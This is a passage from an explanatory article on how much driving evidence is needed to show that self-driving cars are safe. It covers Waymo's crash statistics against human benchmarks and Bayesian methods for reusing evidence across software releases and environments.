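They review ten ways to reduce the required distance. The simplest takes into account that most false braking hurts nobody. If another car is close behind half the time, and its driver then fails to stop one time in five, only one false braking in ten causes a collision. The acceptable rate of false braking is then ten times higher, and 300,000 clean miles are enough. But if one false braking in five actually causes a collision, a car whose false braking is exactly at the true acceptable rate passes the test 22% of the time instead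 of 5%.

Another approach counts a more frequent precursor. A braking system may often predict a collision that isn't coming and yet rarely act on the prediction:

false braking per mile = (false predictions per mile) × (share that lead to braking)

The developer can measure the first factor quickly on the road and the second on recordings from older cars. If the developer has 97.5% confidence in each factor, confidence in their product is at least 95%. The recordings are the weak point because a new car with different sensors may make different false predictions.

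Redundancy can reduce the testing needed even further. If the car brakes wrongly only when two independent sensors err together, and the developer can accept one such error in a million encounters, each sensor may err once in a thousand. A few thousand error-free encounters per sensor can then replace about three million for the whole system, unless something like low sun misleads both sensors at once. Betschinske and colleagues found gaps or unsettled assumptions in every approach they reviewed, and none that could fully replace driving on real roads.

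### A driverless fleet after 271 million miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes the largest comparison. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table shows how many vehicles were involved in crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
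| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 1.06 | 0.05 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |

All four differences are statistically significant, which means chance alone would rarely produce them. The reductions in injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are also significant. The last row represents three crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers.

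That row includes deaths, but Waymo gives no separate figure for them because it has too few miles for a significant result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in four of Waymo's areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. To show a lower rate at 95% confidence, Waymo's cars could have been in at most one. A fleet with a rate 80% lower would have only about a two-in-three chance of meeting that limit.

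Waymo built the human benchmark from police records and mileage in the counties where it operates, using only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. Because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods, it weighted each part of a city by the miles its own cars drove there. It also added the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without those unreported crashes, the human injury-crash rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

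To account for unreported crashes, Teoh and colleagues read the companies' crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%). The human rate weights each city by how much people drive there. Weighting by Waymo's miles instead gives a 67% reduction, so the mix of cities does not explain the result.

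The choice of benchmark matters much more within one city. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for the whole urbanised area. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of that gap, and the weighting by neighbourhood probably explains much of the rest. Waymo's injury rate was 90% lower than the human rate in its own comparison and 76% lower in the institute's, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size.

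Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so nobody can repeat the analysis for Waymo's competitors.

### What the miles cover

The 271 million miles come from five places. The numbers of serious crashes below are calculated from Waymo's published rates.

| Area | Million miles | Change in injury crashes | Serious or fatal crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's |
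|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | −71% | 10 | 1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | −90% | 33 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | −65% | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | −84% | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | −87% | 2 | 0 |

Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would also have had none over that distance about 15% of the time. Its zero in Los Angeles is strong evidence of a reduction, because human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes there. Small samples can also make a fleet look bad. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate in Austin 3% above the human rate, based on two crashes in just over half a million miles.

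Waymo points out that none of these places has appreciable snowfall, so neither its own record nor the human benchmark includes driving in snow. The mileage formula applies to each condition separately. If 0.1% of the miles, or 271,000, had been in snow and nobody had been hurt in them, the upper limit for snowy driving would be 11 injury crashes per million miles, three times the average human rate. With no miles in snow, there is no such limit, even after another billion miles in Phoenix, and the only safe bound is the one for untested conditions in the braking example.

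Wet roads are a less extreme case. In the institute's study, 2 of the 64 Waymo crashes (3%) happened on wet roads, compared with 5% of human crashes. Nobody knows how many miles either group drove in the wet, so we can't calculate crash rates from these shares. Taxis might also avoid the worst weather, or carry more people when it rains.

The comparison leaves out freeways too, because Waymo has driven only limited distances on them. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, and none happened where it was above 45 mph. Even without freeways, human drivers had 8% of their crashes at the lower limits and 20% at the higher ones. The comparison also doesn't correct for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. This probably biases it against Waymo, since human crash rates are higher late at night and 41% of Waymo's crashes happened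 in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

### Software that changes along the way

In a zero-failure test, every run uses the same system. Waymo's total instead combines miles driven by many software releases. Waymo argues that researchers do the same when they pool data from several manufacturers' automatic braking systems to measure the technology's benefit. The total shows whether the service has hurt fewer people than human drivers would have, but it is weaker evidence about the release now on the road.

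Suppose earlier releases drove 250 million miles with 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, and a new release has driven 20 million miles at the human rate of 3.77. The combined rate is 0.74, which is 80% below the human rate, even though the new release is no better than a human driver.

Separating the releases solves this for common events. The totals in Waymo's previous update imply that the fleet drove 50.7 million miles between April and June 2026. At that pace it covers 5 million miles in nine days. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes and Waymo, at its usual rate, would have three or four, so a release that had lost its advantage over human drivers would soon be obvious. For deaths, even a full quarter is too short. If one release drove all 50.7 million miles without a fatal crash, the upper limit on its fatal crash rate would be 5.9 per 100 million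 miles, nearly three times the human rate.

A bad release can also violate the Poisson assumption. All the cars that receive it have the same fault, so one unusual situation, such as a power cut that turns off a city's traffic lights, could cause several crashes in one evening. Those crashes provide less information than the same number spread over a year, just as braking runs provide less information when they are all done on the same wet road.

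Developers can avoid some repeated driving by replaying recorded sensor data through new software. Betschinske and colleagues accept this if the developer has validated the replay and only the software has changed. New sensors, or old ones in a new position, require a full road test because they may detect different things. Waymo (2026) announced in October that a new version of its Ojai vehicle would join the fleet. The 271 million miles were driven before then, so how far they apply to the new version depends on how much its hardware differs.

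### From injuries to deaths

Many safety researchers reply to the RAND figures that nobody has to wait for deaths, because less severe events are frequent enough to measure. They are right that these events can be measured. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison that found 80% fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo summarises, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

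Extending this result to deaths requires the further assumption that fatal crashes fall by about the same share as other crashes. Waymo's breakdown gives some reason for doubt. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment where human drivers would have had 13, a difference that is not statistically significant. If half of all deaths came from intersections and half from head-on crashes, and these reductions held, deaths would fall by about 63%.

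Empty cars also complicate the comparison. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. An empty car has fewer people to injure, however it drives. This can't explain the whole difference, because airbags deploy in empty cars too, and crashes with airbag deployments fell just as sharply.

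One way to test the step is extreme value analysis, which fits a curve to the closest approaches in ordinary driving and extends it to a distance of zero, which is a collision. Betschinske and colleagues describe studies in which the method's estimates agreed with crash statistics and needed far fewer miles than a zero-failure test, but the estimates depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results concern deaths directly, but they are subject to simulator error.

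The serious-injury figures allow a more cautious argument. Every fatal crash also counts as a crash with serious injury or death, so an upper limit on the rate of these crashes is also an upper limit on the rate of fatal ones. Three events in 271.3 million miles give a 95% limit of 2.9 per 100 million miles, without any assumption about how injuries relate to deaths. The human rate for fatal crashes in the institute's study was 2.2, which is below this limit, so the data fall just short of showing that Waymo's cars are no worse.

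If at most three quarters of Waymo's serious crashes are fatal in the long run, its limit for fatal crashes falls to 2.1. This is a mild assumption, since the share among human drivers is roughly one in ten. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the fleet kills fewer people per mile than human drivers on the same kinds of road. The claim that it prevents around 90% of deaths is much less certain, because it requires Waymo's share to be about as low as that of human drivers.

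Both conclusions depend on a count of three. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the case as unknown if it cannot get one in time. Two missed cases would raise the limit from 2.9 to 3.9.

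## Carrying evidence over to a new environment

A fleet that moves to a new city already has a safety record, but the new city may have snow, steeper streets or different traffic. The operator can count every old mile towards the new safety claim, which assumes that the cars are equally safe in both places, or discard them all. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) describe current practice as this all-or-nothing choice and look for an option in between.

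California requires a heavy vehicle to cover 1,000,000 miles before driverless commercial deployment, including 200,000 in the state, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The other 800,000 can come from elsewhere and count in full. If a truck drove the whole distance without an injury crash, the 95% upper limit on its rate would be 3.0 injury crashes per million miles, assuming roads elsewhere are as hard as California's, or 15 if only the Californian miles are relevant.

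### Updating a belief with clean runs

Bayesian updating is the usual way to combine old and new evidence. The tester starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and multiplies each probability by the chance that its failure rate would produce the observed runs. The tester then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. These updated probabilities are called the posterior.

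Suppose the warehouse robot fails on either 1% or 5% of laps, and the tester considers both equally likely. It then completes 20 clean laps. The chance of this is 0.99^20, or 0.818, for the better robot and 0.95^20, or 0.358, for the worse one. The probability that the robot is the better one is now

0.5 × 0.818 / (0.5 × 0.818 + 0.5 × 0.358) = 0.70

After seeing the same 20 laps, a tester who had started at 90% would be at 95%, and one who had started at 10% would be at 20%.

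A tester with no earlier evidence might want a neutral prior, but there is more than one to choose from. In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) calculated how long a car's sensor must run without an error to show, with 95% probability, that it makes at most one dangerous error in 10 million hours. The sensor needs 19.2 million hours with the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when nothing is known, and 30 million with a flat prior, which treats all error rates as equally likely. The classical calculation also gives 30 million. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior because the Jeffreys prior puts more weight on error rates near zero.

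Even a flat prior includes assumptions that most testers would not defend. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) asked how many demands safety software must handle without failure before there is a 99% probability that it will handle the next 46. With a flat prior, the answer is 4,602. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior assigns to three ranges of failure rate, with boundaries at one in a million and one in 10,000, and allowed any shape within each range. The least favourable shape requires 46,861 demands. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the prior's shape within the ranges, for which nobody had any evidence.

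### The worst prior that fits the stated beliefs

Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for making this comparison. The assessor states only a few beliefs, then calculates the lowest confidence in the safety claim that any prior consistent with them would give. In the simplest version, the assessor states only that, with probability θ, the failure rate is at most ε. Here ε is a design goal stricter than p, the limit in the safety claim.

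The worst prior follows from two steps. The probability θ belongs somewhere between zero and ε, and the worst place for it is ε itself, because a robot that fails that often is the least likely of the good robots to produce a clean record. The remaining 1 − θ belongs above ε. Any part of it between ε and p would help the claim, so all of it goes just above p. A robot there is unacceptable by the smallest possible margin, which makes it the bad robot most likely to have a clean record anyway. After n clean runs,

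confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n)

With ε at 1% and p at 5%, this is the two-valued example again.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to road deaths, with p set to the human death rate from the RAND study and ε to a hundredth of that rate. The table gives the number of miles without a death needed for 95% confidence. The figures of 69 million and 476 million miles are from the paper, and the other Bayesian values come from the formula.

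| Belief θ that the design goal is met | Clean laps for the warehouse robot | Miles without a death for the car |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19 | 69 million |
| 50% | 72 | 273 million |
| 10% | 125 | 476 million |
| Classical calculation | 59 | 275 million |

Most of the saving comes from θ rather than from the very ambitious design goal. If the assessor were 90% sure only that the car was twice as safe as human drivers, 137 million miles would be enough, which is still half the classical distance. But the method cannot support a limit stricter than ε, however far the car drives, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below ε.

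The saving also disappears after a single death. Under the worst prior, the good car's death rate then drops from ε to the lowest rate considered possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10^15 miles to allow for events such as a burst tyre. A car that safe would almost never have killed anyone, so the death is strong evidence for the bad car. By their formula, the required distance rises from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. A classical test that allowed one death from the start would require 435 million miles.

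### Operating in steps

Distances like these are still far more than a new manufacturer can cover. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose estimating only the probability that the system will get through its next period of operation without a mishap. If that probability is high enough, the operator runs the next period. If no mishap occurs, that record supports running a longer period.

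Here the prior belief is that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. The worst-case answer depends on that belief and on the length of the next period relative to the clean operation so far:

| Next period, as a multiple of clean operation so far | Prior belief needed for a 90% chance of no mishap | Prior belief needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% |
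| 3 | 80% | 90% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% |

For long periods, nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior belief. For short ones, the record contributes a lot.

In one example, the assessor is 80% sure that a car causes at most one accident in 100 million km, and wants a 90% chance that each period of operation passes without an accident. A rate that low adds so little risk in early operation that the calculation treats it as zero. One accident-free month with a single test car supports three more vehicle-months of driving, so three cars run in the second month and nine in the third. If those months are also accident-free, the fleet has 13 accident-free vehicle-months, which support another 39, or 4.3 months with nine cars.

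If the 80% belief is sound, the chance of a mishap at some point in this early phase is at most about 20%, because a car without dangerous faults gets through every step. The 10% risks therefore don't keep adding up. Small steps make it likely that any dangerous faults will show up while the fleet is small, but they don't make the car less likely to have them.

A growing fleet uses up the margin quickly. If a factory keeps adding cars at a constant rate, a record that supports five times as many further vehicle-months as it contains will last only 1.45 times as long as it took to collect. One mishap reduces the confidence to zero, which Bishop and colleagues consider reasonable because a car should have none so early. They think the method suits simple machines in controlled places, such as an autonomous crane in a factory, throughout their working lives, but suits ordinary cars only at first.

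Each step must also cover the same mix of conditions as the last. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer operation to predict winter, and a single test car cannot sample every region where the later fleet will drive. Operators tend to expand into new places as they add vehicles, so the mix is likely to change just as the steps get large.

### A belief that the new place is no worse

To carry evidence from City A to City B, Zhao and colleagues add a second belief: with probability φ, the car's failure rate in City B is no higher than in City A. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death, and the assessor was 90% sure of the design goal there. The new miles needed in City B, again without a death, depend heavily on φ:

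| Belief φ that City B is no worse | New miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles to the driving required. At 80% confidence, City B requires more driving than City A did, because the assessor had a direct belief about the car's safety in City A but has only the comparison for City B.

Beyond a certain point, more clean miles in City A increase the number of clean miles needed in City B. This happens because the worst prior includes a small chance that the car is almost perfectly safe in City A but not in City B. A very long clean record in City A is more likely in that case than if the car has the same low but ordinary failure rate in both cities.

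In August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues published their result on changed environments, which adds a direct belief about the new environment. In their example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer in one city. They count scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic that the car either handles or fails. The assessor is 80% sure that the car fails at most once in 10,000 winter scenarios, 80% sure of the same for summer, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The claim is that the car fails at most once in 1,000 summer scenarios.

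With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter ones, the reported confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899, where it levels off. Those 1,000 winter scenarios are estimated to add about as much confidence as 120 summer ones.

The confidence values seem too high for the stated beliefs. Without winter evidence, the 2020 formula applies directly to summer and gives 0.827, not 0.844. For the case with 1,000 winter scenarios, consider this prior, which satisfies all three beliefs:

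| Probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | zero | just above 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | just above 1 in 1,000 | the same as in winter |
| 10% | every scenario | 1 in 10,000 |

It gives a confidence of 0.847. The worst-case confidence can't be higher than the confidence under any one prior that the beliefs allow, so 0.899 is not a safe lower limit. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave out their proof, which may rely on a further condition. As in the two-city study, confidence under the prior in the table eventually falls instead of leveling off. It peaks at about 0.86, with some 2,200 winter scenarios.

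The exchange rate changes less under the harsher prior, where 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones. To reach 95% confidence, the tester would need 1,731 clean summer scenarios without the winter record and 1,568 with it. The classical calculation requires 2,995, so the unproved 80% belief about summer reduces testing far more than the 1,000 winter scenarios do.

### From dry roads to icy ones

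The winter-to-summer example moves from a harder environment to one that should be easier. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues justify the 90% belief by the drop in the share of adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, from 14% to 9%. This is sensible but not conclusive, because summer's adverse scenarios could be of another kind, such as low sun. If they caused failures twice as often as winter's, adverse scenarios would cause more failures in summer than in winter, since 2 × 9% is more than 14%. If both seasons contain the same conditions in different proportions, the tester can reweight the results by condition and doesn't need φ.

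Runs on dry roads don't support a safety claim about icy ones in the constructed braking example, where the car stops in time on a dry road with good grip but not on ice. The probability φ that ice is no worse is therefore practically zero. In the two-city model, the worst-case confidence is zero whenever φ is at or below 1 − θ, so even an assessor who is 90% sure of the car on dry roads would need φ to be above 10% to gain any confidence about ice from the dry runs. A 95% claim about ice therefore takes 59 clean runs on ice, on separate days if runs on the same day are alike.

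The calculation gives this answer only if the assessor estimates φ honestly. Someone who reused the 90% from the seasonal example would be counting stops on dry asphalt as evidence that the car can stop on ice. The first icy run would expose the mistake in this extreme case, but a milder deterioration is more dangerous. A car that fails 10% of its runs on the new surface will still pass five in a row 59% of the time, so a tester who uses old evidence to justify only five new runs will often miss the problem.

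Old evidence is worth most when the old environment was the harder one, as in a braking test at the worst friction.

### What the operating logs leave out

Assessors usually get old evidence from a log kept for another purpose. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines what happens when the log records failures but not their type. Its example is a safety monitor that checks a self-driving car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger.

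Leaving the type of error out of the log makes no difference until the first failure, but then it can matter a great deal. Suppose the monitor has made about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. The assessor needs roughly 10 trillion further correct decisions to return to 95% confidence if the log gives the type of error, but the calculation requires only about a thousandth as many if the log records just "failure".

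The figure of 10 trillion decisions applies only if the assessor can state a minimum rate for each type of error. If the assessor can state a minimum only for the two types combined, no number of correct decisions is enough. The assessor's beliefs then allow for a good monitor that never intervenes needlessly, so a single needless intervention rules that monitor out and leaves only bad ones. If the log doesn't record which type of error occurred, that monitor can't be ruled out, and the result is less pessimistic.

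A vaguer log therefore produces a more favourable result, even though the method always takes the worst prior. The guarantee covers the choice of prior but doesn't cover facts missing from the data. Salako and Muhammad suggest repeating the calculation for every combination of error types that the log allows and reporting the lowest confidence. A similar problem arises when a car changes environment. If the old log doesn't record the road surface, nobody can tell how many of the car's clean miles were on wet roads.

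### Whether the beliefs deserve trust

One objection is that θ and φ are themselves unproved. Betschinske and colleagues accept that Bayesian methods could use knowledge from earlier vehicle programmes, but know of no standard way to turn it into a prior without adding unmeasurable uncertainty. They also note that a small software change can alter a system's behaviour enough to make old data unrepresentative.

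Defenders of the conservative method reply that it at least makes the assessor's beliefs explicit. Reviewers can ask an assessor who writes "90% sure" to explain why, and the calculation doesn't supplement the stated beliefs with a probability distribution chosen for convenience. Salako and Muhammad concede that it is still an open question how best to obtain such beliefs from mixed evidence.

The prior still matters when an analysis leaves it out. Berk and colleagues consider a classical test at the 5% level that systems meeting their target pass half the time. If only one in five tested systems meets its target, nearly 30% of those that pass miss theirs.

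The reply is right about the shape of the prior but doesn't protect against a wrong θ. Suppose an assessor sets θ at 90% for the car when 50% would have been fair. After 69 million miles without a death, the formula gives 95% confidence instead of 68%. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would cover that distance without a death 47% of the time, but it would pass the classical test only 5% of the time.

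Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ partly on the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults. By the zero-failure rule, supporting a θ of 90% this way takes 29 comparable systems that all met the goal. If the goal is one hundredth of the human death rate, each of the 29 would need about 27 billion miles without a death to show that it met the goal. A simple emergency-stop device with a modest target might have that kind of track record, but no self-driving car does.
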